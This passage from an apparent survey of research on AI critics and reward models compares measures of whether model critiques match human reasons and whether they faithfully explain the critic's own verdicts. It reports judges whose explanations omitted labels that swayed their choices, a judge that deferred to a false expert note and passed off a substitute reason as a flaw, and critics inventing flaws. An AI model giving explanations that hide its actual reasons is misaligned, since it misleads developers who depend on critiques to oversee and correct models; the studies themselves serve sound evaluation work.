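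The checklist also can't show which complaint decided the verdict. A's ads exceed 100 characters only because of their hashtags (none is longer than 95 without them), so deleting the hashtags would remove two of the human complaints at once. A would still lack the product name. If the user meant 100 words, A never broke the limit. A repair experiment would be needed to find out which of these problems mattered to the raters.

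### Scores for 19 models

The researchers scored 19 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and several versions of Claude. All of them picked the human-preferred response roughly 76% to 82% of the time. Their Rationale Consistency varied much more, from about 0.2 to about 0.4. GPT-5 scored 0.36. The score for o3-mini was 0.21, almost 50% lower than o3's, although the two picked the preferred response about equally often.

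Even the best models made only about 40% of the points on the human checklists. Part of the shortfall probably comes from pairs on which the model chose the wrong response, because the formula averages over every pair. If a model with 80% accuracy matched no checklist points on the pairs it got wrong, an overall score of 0.4 would mean an average of 0.5 on the pairs it got right.

To test whether the scores depend on the grading model, Wang and colleagues replaced Qwen-Plus with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The scores barely changed (*R*² = 0.983, where 1 means that one set of scores predicts the other perfectly). But this test compares each graded model's average score, so the two graders could still disagree about many individual matches. They could also share the same mistakes.

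The researchers also built a benchmark of creative writing with different annotators. They collected 350 pairs and kept the 207 on which the annotators agreed. The rankings of nine models on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be an identical order. But the four best models each moved two places. GPT-5 fell from first to third, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from third to first. The measure seems better at separating strong models from weak ones than at ranking the strong ones.

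The paper uses the term "deceptive alignment" for a model that makes the right choice for the wrong reasons. Safety researchers normally use the term for a model that has goals its developers did not intend and behaves well during training so that they won't change those goals. A low Rationale Consistency score is not evidence that a model is doing this. For example, o3-mini could have produced its explanation of the ads just by reading the headings.

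### Correct choices with critiques that don't match

A simpler approach is to count how often a model makes the correct choice but gives a critique that doesn't match the human one. In their work on natural language feedback, Wang and colleagues call this outcome-process inconsistency. On HelpSteer3's validation set, it affected 26.1% of correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% by a specialized 7-billion-parameter reward model. When models made the wrong choice, their critiques almost never matched the human ones.

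The same researchers found very little inconsistency when models solved math problems. These problems usually have many possible wrong answers, so a model that reasons badly is unlikely to reach the right one.

To compare critiques, the researchers have a model extract the arguments from each and measure the overlap. Their preferred version uses only the core arguments, leaving out nitpicks, and combines precision *P* and recall *R* in a single score:

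F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The training experiments score critiques by F1, which, unlike Rationale Consistency, penalizes extra arguments. A critique passes if its F1 is above 0.5. Suppose the human critique has two core arguments and the model's critique includes both. The model's critique passes if it adds two other arguments (F1 of 0.67) but fails if it adds four (F1 of exactly 0.5).

The researchers validated the method on 49 critiques that they had labeled as correct or incorrect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the core arguments, it agreed with the label in 45 cases. When it judged the critique directly, without extracting and comparing arguments, it agreed in only 36. GPT-5 mini, a cheaper model, agreed in 42 and 24 cases, respectively. The human comments therefore seem to provide information that these models couldn't reliably work out on their own.

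With only 49 cases, a result of 45 correct is compatible with a true accuracy of about 81% to 97%. The corresponding error rate of 3% to 19% is large compared with the estimated inconsistency of 26%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the critiques for the published percentages, including its own.

### Spurious Correctness

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compare each model's explanation with a single reference explanation. Their measure, Spurious Correctness, is the share of correct choices whose explanation fails that comparison:

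Spurious Correctness = correct choices with a failing explanation / all correct choices

In their example, a user froze during a presentation. A model picks the first of two replies because its bulleted list is easy to scan. The reference explanation for picking the same reply is that it is kind, while the other is clinical. The model's choice is correct, but its explanation fails because it doesn't mention this reason.

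Gemini 3 Pro grades the model's explanation. It identifies the decisive factors in the reference explanation, checks whether the model's explanation includes them, and then gives a verdict of correct or incorrect. An explanation also fails if it contains made-up reasons or conflicts with the reference.

The researchers used three datasets. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro merged the three raters' comments into one reference explanation. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference have no such comments, so the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro which response was preferred and asked it to write a justification. Only the HelpSteer3 results therefore concern agreement with reasons that people stated.

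| Model | Correct choices, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, HelpSteer3 | Spurious, RewardBench 2 | Spurious, PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 76.0% | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 79.9% | 12.5% | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 15.7% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
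| GPT-5 (chat) | 77.5% | 20.5% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (chat) | 75.9% | 24.9% | 13.9% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 77.5% | 29.5% | 18.9% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 16.2% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

On HelpSteer3, these models' accuracy differs by less than six percentage points, but their Spurious Correctness ranges from 5.6% to 59.0%. RRM-32B, a specialized reward model, chose correctly slightly more often than Qwen3-14B but gave far more failing explanations. GPT-5 and Claude gave better explanations when they reasoned at length before answering, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse on all three datasets when it did so.

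An obvious weakness of the table is that Gemini 3 Pro, which got the best score, also wrote the reference explanations and graded all the models. The circularity is greatest on the two datasets without human comments, where Gemini 3 Pro grades itself by comparing two explanations it wrote for the same choice. On PPE-Preference, it picked the preferred response less often than GPT-5 or Claude, but 98.4% of its explanations for correct choices passed.

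Any preference Gemini has for its own reasoning can't explain the whole table, because GPT-5 and Claude, which come from other companies, also do much better than the small open models. Lai and colleagues compared Gemini's grades with human grades on 53 explanations and found close agreement, with an F1 of 0.904. But Qwen3-14B had written all 53, so the comparison couldn't test whether Gemini is too lenient with its own explanations.

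The reference explanations may also differ from what the raters thought. When raters disagreed, Gemini 3 Pro was instructed to favor objective errors over tone or style, and to give less weight to nitpicks. This makes for a sensible review of the responses, but it could leave out the real reason for the verdict, for instance if people preferred the kind reply about the presentation because its bullets were easy to read.

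### Why the numbers differ so much

The same model can look good or bad depending on the measure. On HelpSteer3 pairs, 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices had a mismatched critique as measured by outcome-process inconsistency, compared with 12.4% as measured by Spurious Correctness. GPT-5 made 36% of the points on the human checklists, but 88% of its correct choices had an explanation that passed Gemini 3 Pro's grading.

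These results are compatible, because an explanation can pass Gemini 3 Pro's test by naming the main difference between two responses while omitting most of the other complaints collected from three raters. Naming the main difference matters more for faithfulness to the human verdict, provided that it was the main difference for the raters. The Rationale Consistency checklists don't show whether it was, because they weight all points equally, and the R-Align references depend on Gemini 3 Pro's judgment of what was decisive.

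The measures also treat extra complaints differently. If a critic gives five reasons, of which two match items on a four-item checklist and three describe flaws that aren't there, its Rationale Consistency is 0.5, the same as if those three had been valid. Unmatched arguments lower the F1 score equally whether they describe invented flaws or real ones that the raters didn't mention. Only the R-Align grading instructions single out invented reasons, and they depend on Gemini 3 Pro to recognize them.

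Critics can lose credit for valid points that the raters didn't mention. In one pair from the Rationale Consistency paper, both responses list fighting moves for a video game character called Valencia Inferno, and one misspells the name as "Valcia." A model that pointed out the misspelling scored 0 out of 3 because the raters had complained instead about a wrong name for the setting, inconsistent formatting and a missing section.

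Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several valid lines of reasoning can lead to the same choice. They argue that this matters little in practice because strong models rarely fail their test, which suggests that good judges converge on the same reasons. But a language model wrote those reasons, so the result could equally mean that strong models judge responses by similar criteria, whether or not people share them.

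Another option is to use no reference reasons. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) assesses whether a model's explanation is valid and whether it fits the model's own verdict. This avoids penalizing a critic for a good point that no rater made. But it doesn't compare the critique with people's reasons, so a critique could do well while naming only flaws that the raters didn't mind.

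More recent work hasn't established how often the strongest models name the reasons people gave. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues reported a measure called Core Evidence Recall on HelpSteer3 pairs whose raters had agreed. A model they prompted but didn't train recovered 42.1% of the reference evidence, and 27.6% of its correct choices were spurious. The 42.1% can't be compared with the top Rationale Consistency score, which is similar, because Qwen3.7-Max produced the reference evidence. The reward models that Chen and colleagues trained have only 4 or 8 billion parameters. The leading models in the other studies, such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025, so their scores don't show how well today's best critics would do.

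### How well two people would match

A score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing what a person would score. If one rater's reasons usually covered 90% of another's, the best models would be far behind people, but if they covered 40%, the models would match raters' reasons about as well as raters match one another's. The Rationale Consistency scores have no such human baseline, and the two checks on their reliability don't provide one. Agreement between grading models shows only that the matching is repeatable, and a stable ranking on creative writing shows only that the same models tend to do well.

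The paper prints shortened versions of three raters' separate comments for two HelpSteer3 pairs, which allows a rough calculation. In the Thatcher case, one rater made two of the three points on the checklist and, counting generously, the other two made one each. The other pair answers a question about the television series *Continuum*, and its checklist has four points. One rater complained about an irrelevant detail in one response and an invented plot in the other, and would score 2/4. Another objected to an unsupported claim about debt collection, and the third found the writing confusing, so each would score 1/4.

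The six sets of comments average 0.39, about the same as the best models. Two examples that the researchers chose for other purposes can't establish a human baseline, and the raters weren't trying to list five reasons. But the calculation also favors the raters, because the checklist was made from their own comments. In the *Continuum* case, no two raters made the same point, so each would score zero against a checklist made from the other two raters' comments.

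Each rater may have noticed a different real problem, or noticed several and written down one, so they weren't necessarily careless or in conflict. Combining their comments produces a more complete list of flaws, but the list may not describe any one rater's reasons. A critic that matched all four points on the *Continuum* checklist would have described the two responses more fully than any rater did, but it still might not have identified why any one rater chose as they did.

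HelpSteer3 would allow a proper human baseline. For each pair of responses, researchers could build the checklist from two raters' comments and score the third rater's comments against it, as they would a model's critique. The rater and the model would need to give the same number of reasons, because a model with five attempts has an advantage over a person who wrote one sentence. Scoring only pairs on which the raters chose the same response would show how much people's reasons differ when their verdicts agree.

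## Whether a critique explains the critic's own verdict

A model can write a critique that matches every reason people gave but base its score on something else. This matters most when developers use the scores to train another model, because they may read the critiques to learn what the scores reward. If the scores were based on something else, the developers will look for problems in the wrong place.

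*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, to check whether each critique logically supports its verdict. This would catch a critic that praises an answer and then fails it. But a reason can support a verdict without having produced it. A critic that failed all long answers because of their length could cite a real fault in each one, and all its critiques would pass the check. To find out what produced a verdict, researchers have to change a possible cause, such as length, and see whether the verdict changes.

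### Editing the critique

Terentowicz and colleagues studied critics that list and explain a text's faults before scoring it. They edited the lists and had the critics score the unchanged texts again. Each fault has a severity from 1 to 5, and the overall score also has five levels. They raised or lowered the severity numbers by one or two points, had a model rewrite the explanations to make the faults sound more or less serious, or did both. They also deleted faults and added synthetic ones. The most drastic edit added a "critical error" that covered the whole text, had the maximum severity and supposedly ruined the text's quality.

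The critics were three open models from 2024: Nemotron 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They judged stories from the HANNA dataset and news summaries from the SummEval and QAGS datasets. The table gives the share of scores that changed after three of the edits. The "milder" and "more severe" edits lowered and raised the severity of every fault by two points, changing both the number and the wording.

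| Texts | Critic | All faults milder | All faults more severe | Critical error added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANNA stories | Nemotron | 93% | 26% | 19% |
| HANNA stories | Gemma | 65% | 55% | 22% |
| HANNA stories | Qwen | 83% | 75% | 44% |
| SummEval summaries | Nemotron | 56% | 61% | 66% |
| SummEval summaries | Gemma | 86% | 79% | 71% |
| SummEval summaries | Qwen | 55% | 68% | 50% |
| QAGS summaries | Nemotron | 43% | 44% | 51% |
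| QAGS summaries | Gemma | 56% | 59% | 47% |
| QAGS summaries | Qwen | 54% | 36% | 24% |

The critical error left most story scores unchanged, whichever model was judging. It had more effect on summaries, but 29% to 76% of those scores stayed the same too.

Deleting faults also had a limited effect. The researchers took summaries for which Nemotron had listed two, three or four factual faults and deleted all but one. Only 32% to 37% of the scores changed. The scale had only five levels, so in some of the other cases the effect may have been too small to change the score. But deleting faults also moved some scores the wrong way, typically lowering them in 1% to 3% of cases, and in up to 18% for some combinations of model and criterion.

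The critics were also inconsistent about which edits mattered. When Nemotron judged stories, making every fault milder changed 93% of its scores, but deleting two faults changed only 7%. Terentowicz and colleagues conclude that critics respond more to how serious an explanation sounds than to the severity number. This was mostly true in their results for edits that made faults milder. But when the edits made faults two points more severe, on all three datasets Gemma and Qwen changed their scores more often in response to the number than to the wording.

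An unchanged score is hard to interpret because the critic can still see the text. Suppose a critic marks down the refund email for its wrong deadline, and someone deletes that complaint from the critique. The deadline is still wrong, so the critic may notice it again and give the same score. In that case the original critique was right about the cause, even though deleting the complaint changed nothing. The critical error is a false complaint, so a critic that ignores it may simply be reading the text carefully. The test therefore measures how much the score depends on the written critique, which only partly shows whether the critique names the real causes.

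### Adding up the penalties

A critic called TIGERScore assigns a penalty to each fault it lists and adds the penalties to get the final score, so deleting a four-point fault must change the score by exactly four points. Terentowicz and colleagues describe this as full faithfulness to the score, but note that the trade-off is a weaker correlation between TIGERScore's scores and human judgments.

The sum ensures that the listed penalties produced the total, but not that each penalty was given for the reason written beside it. A critic biased against long answers could take off four points for "unclear wording" whenever an answer is long. Its explanation would be misleading even though the arithmetic was correct.

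### Editing the work

Researchers can edit the work to test more directly whether the named flaw affected the verdict. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward models that give only a number. A separate model looks at two responses and proposes a behavior, such as giving a concrete example, that might explain why one scored higher. The researchers add that behavior to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if adding the behavior raises the reward model's score and removing it lowers the score.

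GPT-4o's explanations passed both edits 35% to 38% of the time across three reward models. If the edits had moved scores up or down at random, about 25% would have passed. He et al. then trained smaller models to prefer explanations that had passed, and those models' explanations passed 38% to 48% of the time.

GPT-4o was explaining another model's scores, so its low pass rate doesn't show how well critics explain their own. The edits are also imperfect, because adding an example lengthens a response, and a reward model that favors length would raise the score even if it didn't value examples. The same method could still test a critic that writes its own explanations. It also avoids the problem with the refund email, because correcting the deadline leaves no wrong deadline for the critic to find again.

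### Swapping an irrelevant label

Another kind of test leaves both the work and the critique alone and changes something that shouldn't matter. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a dataset of explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. The test works like this:

1. The judge sees two responses and a false label for each. For example, the labels may date the first response to 2025 and the second to 1950.
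2. The judge picks the better response and briefly explains why.
3. The researchers swap the labels and ask again.
4. They check whether the choice changed and whether the explanation mentioned the label.

This produces two measures:

Verdict Shift Rate = share of pairs where the judge picks the first response under one labeling − share where it picks the first response after the swap

Cue Acknowledgment Rate = explanations that cite the label as a reason / all explanations

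The researchers define the Verdict Shift Rate as the proportion of verdicts that flip, but they calculate it as this difference. Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so the true proportion can be higher.

On ELI5, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled as newer and 42% of the time when it was labeled as older, a shift of 30 points. Gemini shifted by 16 points. GPT-4o shifted by 18 points when the labels attributed one answer to an expert and the other to an unknown source. Neither judge ever acknowledged any of the labels in its explanations, for a Cue Acknowledgment Rate of zero. Both wrote about qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

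Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, repeated the test with six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The average shift was about 18 points on ELI5 and 23 points on LitBench, while judges acknowledged the label in about 10% and 2% of explanations. These averages hide very different patterns:

| Judge | Texts | Label | Size of verdict shift | Label acknowledged |
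|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | LitBench | Date | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | LitBench | Education | 74 points | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ELI5 | Date | 37 points | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | ELI5 | Date | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | ELI5 | Ethnicity | 3 points | 46% |
| GPT-4o | ELI5 | Gender | 2 points | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku's explanations are the most misleading of these, because they never mentioned the date, which had a huge effect on its verdicts. GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned gender, but that omission was correct because gender hardly affected its choices. Qwen3's explanations often mentioned ethnicity, even though the label made almost no difference to its verdicts. Mentioning a label therefore doesn't necessarily make an explanation more faithful.

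The Cue Acknowledgment Rate has no obvious target, because it counts every explanation. If swapping the labels changes 30 verdicts in 100, a faithful critic would mention the label only in its explanations for those 30 pairs, so its rate would be around 30%. A rate of 100% would be a sign of error, and a rate of zero would be too low. Counting acknowledgments only for the pairs whose verdict changed would be more informative.

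### Labels on nearly identical summaries

A label could also tip a close decision between two good answers, which is less serious than overriding a clear difference in quality. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) mostly used pairs of summaries that differed little in quality. One model wrote both summaries in these pairs as paraphrases with the same content. When two people checked 100 of the pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties.

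Five small open models judged 1,000 pairs of summaries with no labels, with labels attributing summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older method, and with those labels reversed. Mistral 7B picked summary 1 in 550 cases without labels and in all 1,000 with either set of labels. Zephyr 7B picked it in 510 cases without labels and also in all 1,000 with either set. Both reacted to the presence of labels but not to their content. Swapping the labels produced no net shift for three of the five judges and shifts of 10 and 20 points for the other two, so a study that only swapped labels would have missed most of the effect.

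Tapwal and colleagues also had judges decide under the reversed labels and then revealed the correct ones. The judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. Some of these changes were probably reactions to being corrected, since Mistral chose the same summary under either labeling but still changed its verdict in 76% of cases.

The researchers then tried making judges collect their evidence before choosing. Each judge first wrote notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting supporting passages. It couldn't change the notes afterward and had to score the summaries from the notes alone. This reduced the share of verdicts that changed after the reveal to between 5% and 22%. Asking judges to consider the same four criteria without fixing their notes in advance hardly helped, and 76% to 82% of verdicts still changed.

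Part of the improvement may come from ties. Judges using fixed notes called 82% to 94% of the unlabeled pairs a tie, while judges that simply picked a winner never did, although they had the option. A judge that has declared a tie has less reason to change its verdict when the labels change. A tie was usually the right answer, so the judging did improve, but the ties make it harder to tell how much the explanations improved.

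Tapwal and colleagues also compared explanations numerically and found that those written with labels differed greatly from those written without them, even when the judge reached the same verdict. This comparison can't show whether the reasons changed or only the wording. The researchers treat stability under irrelevant labels as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A critic could ignore every label and still misreport which features of the summary affected its verdict.

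### Judges that can check the work

Most of these judges are small or old, and all of them could only read. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested newer models that could also run code, query databases and inspect files. The judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task. In some runs, the researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite of the verdict the judge gave without the note.

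With the note, a judge got up to 40% of its previously correct verdicts wrong, depending on the model and the type of task. A panel of three models then compared the judge's work with and without the note. In 67% of the verdicts that became wrong for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 75% for Claude Opus 4.7, the panel found that the judge had investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before following the note.

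Some of the resulting explanations gave the judge's actual reason. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there, then failed the agent and wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." This critique is faithful to the verdict because it gives the expert's note as the reason. But the verdict is wrong, and the critique identifies no flaw in the agent's work.

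In another case, the judge found a substitute reason. The task asked for three different, nonempty macros (stored sequences of keystrokes) for a text editor. The judge rated the work 100% complete without a note but 88% with one, saying that two of the macros weren't "meaningful," which the task never required. While working, the judge had guessed that the earlier reviewer objected to those two macros. Its final explanation presented the objection as a flaw in the work, so someone who read only that explanation would think the judge simply had high standards.

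### Whether leaving out a cause is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers read too much into a model's failure to mention something that influenced its answer. They studied models that reason in writing before answering multiple-choice questions, and added a hint, such as that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. The usual test labels the reasoning unfaithful if the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the reasoning may just be incomplete, because many influences act on a model at once and a short explanation has to leave some out.

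They support this with three main experiments on reasoning that the usual test would reject:

- **Removing the reasoning.** They replaced the whole text with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did. The reasoning had therefore affected those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.
- **Sampling repeatedly.** They generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a smaller group would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% in groups of 16. It stayed below 50% for two small Llama models, and larger groups made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or in black squares marking an answer.
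- **Transplanting the reasoning.** They took the reasoning a model wrote after seeing the hint and attached it to the question without the hint. They then measured how much this raised the probability of the hinted answer.

The last experiment estimates an indirect effect:

Indirect effect = average of [*p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)]

Here *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, *x* is the question without the hint, *c* is the reasoning written without the hint, and *c*ₕ is the reasoning written with it. For the professor hint, the effect was above zero for all three small models on every dataset. The hint therefore raised the probability of the hinted answer partly by changing the written reasoning, even though that reasoning did not include the hint.

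The sampling result is the least convincing. A model that mentions a hint in 13% of its responses has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 tries. A person usually reads one critique, which would leave out the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava argue that if mentions were a matter of luck, the chance of at least one mention would rise with more tries for every type of hint. But if a model almost never mentions a certain type, that chance would barely rise even if mentions were a matter of luck.

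The transplant result is stronger, but reasoning can pass on a bias without revealing it. Suppose the label "expert" leads a critic to write that an answer is clearer, and this remark then leads it to choose that answer. The remark contributed to the verdict, but the reader can't tell that the critic might have made the same remark about the other answer if the labels had been reversed.

The objection mainly weakens conclusions drawn from the Cue Acknowledgment Rate. The judges in the label-swapping studies had to give a brief reason, so they may have named one real influence and left out another. Even with a rate of zero, an answer's completeness could have influenced GPT-4o's verdict while the date tipped a close decision.

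But the transplant argument does not apply to GPT-4o in those studies. The required format put the choice before the reason, and the model writes from beginning to end, so the written reason came too late to influence the choice. The objection also doesn't affect the Verdict Shift Rates, because the labels changed verdicts whatever the explanations said, or the results from deleting listed faults, which don't depend on whether a critique mentions a cue. Zaman and Srivastava themselves recommend tests that alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

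Part of the dispute is about the word "faithful." *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats completeness as one component of faithfulness, alongside whether the reasoning is sufficient and necessary for the answer. In one experiment, a model learned to follow hints in arithmetic problems but seldom mentioned them, which counts as a failure of completeness. If faithfulness is a matter of degree, the size of the omitted influence matters more than the choice of term. Omitting a label is minor if the label tips only a few close decisions, but it hides most of the explanation if the label shifts verdicts by 71 points.

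Acknowledgment rates also depend on the method used to measure them. *Lie to Me* (2026) used two automatic methods to classify whether reasoning models had acknowledged hints. For hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with people, one method gave a rate of 53.9% and the other 97.3%. Zaman and Srivastava's classifier was unreliable, since only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the test with three dots on reasoning that contained no literal reference to the hint, and their findings held.

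### Faithful critics and human verdicts

A critique can accurately explain the critic's score without identifying the flaws that drive human judgments. If a critic took off a point for every contraction and listed each one, its critiques would fully explain its verdicts, but few readers would reject a text for its contractions.

A critic's scores can also agree with people's scores even when its critiques don't explain the scores it gives. In the study by Terentowicz and colleagues, the critics' scores had average correlations with human scores between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the dataset and model, yet many of the critics' scores stayed the same when the list of faults changed. A developer who checks only the correlation won't learn whether the critiques explain the critics' scores or the human ones.

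Ignoring irrelevant labels can even make a critic less able to explain a human verdict. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, the author's name swayed some of the reviewers, and a critic that ignores names could not identify that influence on their verdicts.

A critique that faithfully explains the critic's own verdict is most useful when that verdict differs from people's. If a critic rejects an answer that people like, and its critique cites the informal tone, a developer can make the tone formal and collect both verdicts again. If the critic now accepts the answer and people like it no better, the tone affects the critic's verdict but not theirs. If the critic had actually rejected the answer for its length, changing the tone would not change its verdict, and the developer would still not know why the two verdicts differed.

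## Nitpicks and invented flaws

A critic that can't tell which flaw drove a person's verdict can still improve its chances of naming that flaw by making more complaints. But each extra complaint may be trivial or false. If, for example, one complaint in ten is false and the mistakes are independent, a critique with ten complaints has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of containing at least one false complaint.

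The way people ask for a critique can also lead to false complaints. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one, and asked whether each program met its requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the most detailed asked for an explanation and a corrected program. The more detailed prompts led to more misjudgments, with models reporting errors in correct programs.

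The most detailed prompt required a verdict first, then an explanation and a correction only if the verdict was no. The explanation came after the verdict and could not have influenced it, so asking for an explanation was probably enough to make the models reject more programs.

### True but trivial, or false

Someone can expose an invented flaw by comparing the complaint with the work. Recognizing a nitpick also requires judging how much the flaw matters, which depends on who is reading the work and what it is for.

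OpenAI's CriticGPT both nitpicked and invented flaws when it reviewed Python programs that encrypt and decrypt a string. It reported that one program didn't handle messages that aren't strings, which is true but trivial because the task specified a string. It also identified a real defect in the program, which returned the decrypted message as raw bytes instead of text.

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT invented at least one of the flaws it reported in another program, but they don't identify which. The comment that the program discarded the tag that would reveal tampering with the message is correct. The invented flaw is therefore probably in the other specific comment, that the program imported its encryption library under the wrong name.

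A nitpick mostly wastes the reader's time, while an invented flaw can lead someone to change work that was already right. Both can distract from the flaw that decided the human's judgment. A nitpick can even be the decisive flaw if the person judging is unreasonable, as when a supervisor rejects a good letter over one comma.

### How CriticGPT compared with human reviewers

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on Python code written by ChatGPT. Contractors had planted some of the bugs, and the others were naturally occurring bugs that earlier raters had cited when giving low scores. OpenAI asked the contractors to confirm that a model critic missed each planted bug in at least one of three attempts. The planted bugs were harder to find and more severe on average than the natural ones.

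Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They saw a description of the known bug and rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught that bug, missed severe problems, or contained a nitpick or an invented bug, and on how concise and how good it was.

The ratings for nitpicks and invented bugs measure how sure the contractor was that a critique contained at least one, not how many it contained. A critique with one nitpick and a critique with six could both get a 7, which means the contractor was sure.

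OpenAI trained CriticGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using a reward model that predicted the overall ratings. On the naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time, and to ChatGPT's equally often. On the planted bugs, they preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

The human critics were experienced contractors, but McAleese and colleagues don't claim they were the best reviewers available. The researchers think the contractors caught fewer bugs than the models mainly because they made fewer comments. In the part of the training data that included human critiques, those critiques averaged 126 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 310 for the models'.

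CriticGPT's critiques contained many more nitpicks and invented bugs than those of human contractors, though fewer than ChatGPT's. Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT produced fewer of them than CriticGPT alone but more than unaided contractors. The teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, probably because contractors deleted many of its bad comments and kept the good ones. Contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided contractors 60% of the time.

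The results on nitpicks are less certain than those on catching bugs, because contractors agreed much more often about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about whether it contained nitpicks. They also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially when they had no bug description.

The 63% preference doesn't measure how often CriticGPT named the flaw behind the original rater's low score. OpenAI told contractors to favor critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, so they could prefer a critique that missed that flaw but described other real bugs well.

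The contractors' preference also doesn't show that critiques help people judge code. In a separate experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, and they couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early critic model made no significant difference, because the critic couldn't find the bugs either.

### Choosing how many complaints to make

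Training made CriticGPT more cautious. It made fewer false complaints than ChatGPT but could also miss more of the naturally occurring problems, and it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. To make its critiques more complete without training it again, OpenAI used a method called Force Sampling Beam Search. The search controls how many passages of the answer CriticGPT quotes and comments on:

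1. The search forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage, so that it has to comment on something. The critic writes four versions of the critique.
2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The search reopens the end of each one and forces the critic to quote another passage. The critic writes four continuations of each, which makes eight new critiques.
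4. The search again keeps the best two and repeats the process until it has run four rounds. This produces 28 critiques, four from the first round and eight from each of the other three.
5. The search chooses the critique with the highest total:

Total = reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

This example uses invented scores for the refund email, whose decisive flaw was its cold tone. The bold totals mark the critique the search would choose.

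| Complaints in the critique | Passages | Reward model's score | Total with bonus of 0.1 | Total with bonus of 0.3 | Total with bonus of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadline | 1 | 2.0 | **2.1** | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Wrong deadline, cold tone, misspelling | 3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | **2.5** | 3.1 |
| The same three, a missing comma, and a false claim that the shop never refunds kettles | 5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 | **3.3** |

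Raising the bonus from 0.1 to 0.3 adds the decisive flaw and the misspelling to the chosen critique. Raising it to 0.5 adds only a nitpick and an invented rule. The bonus is the same for true and false complaints, so only the reward model's score protects against false ones.

OpenAI tried four bonus sizes, with which CriticGPT's critiques quoted an average of two, three, four or five passages. Most of the reported results use the bonus that averaged four passages. Larger bonuses produced more comprehensive critiques but also more spurious claims. Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT wrote critiques with fewer spurious claims than similarly comprehensive critiques written by a model alone.

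McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for training an assistant. To find out, they would have to collect a full set of human ratings at each setting and train an assistant on each set, which they considered too expensive.

### How often developers act on review comments

OpenAI's next code reviewer makes fewer, more reliable comments, even though it misses more bugs as a result. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They want a comment to appear only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

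Expected value = *P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

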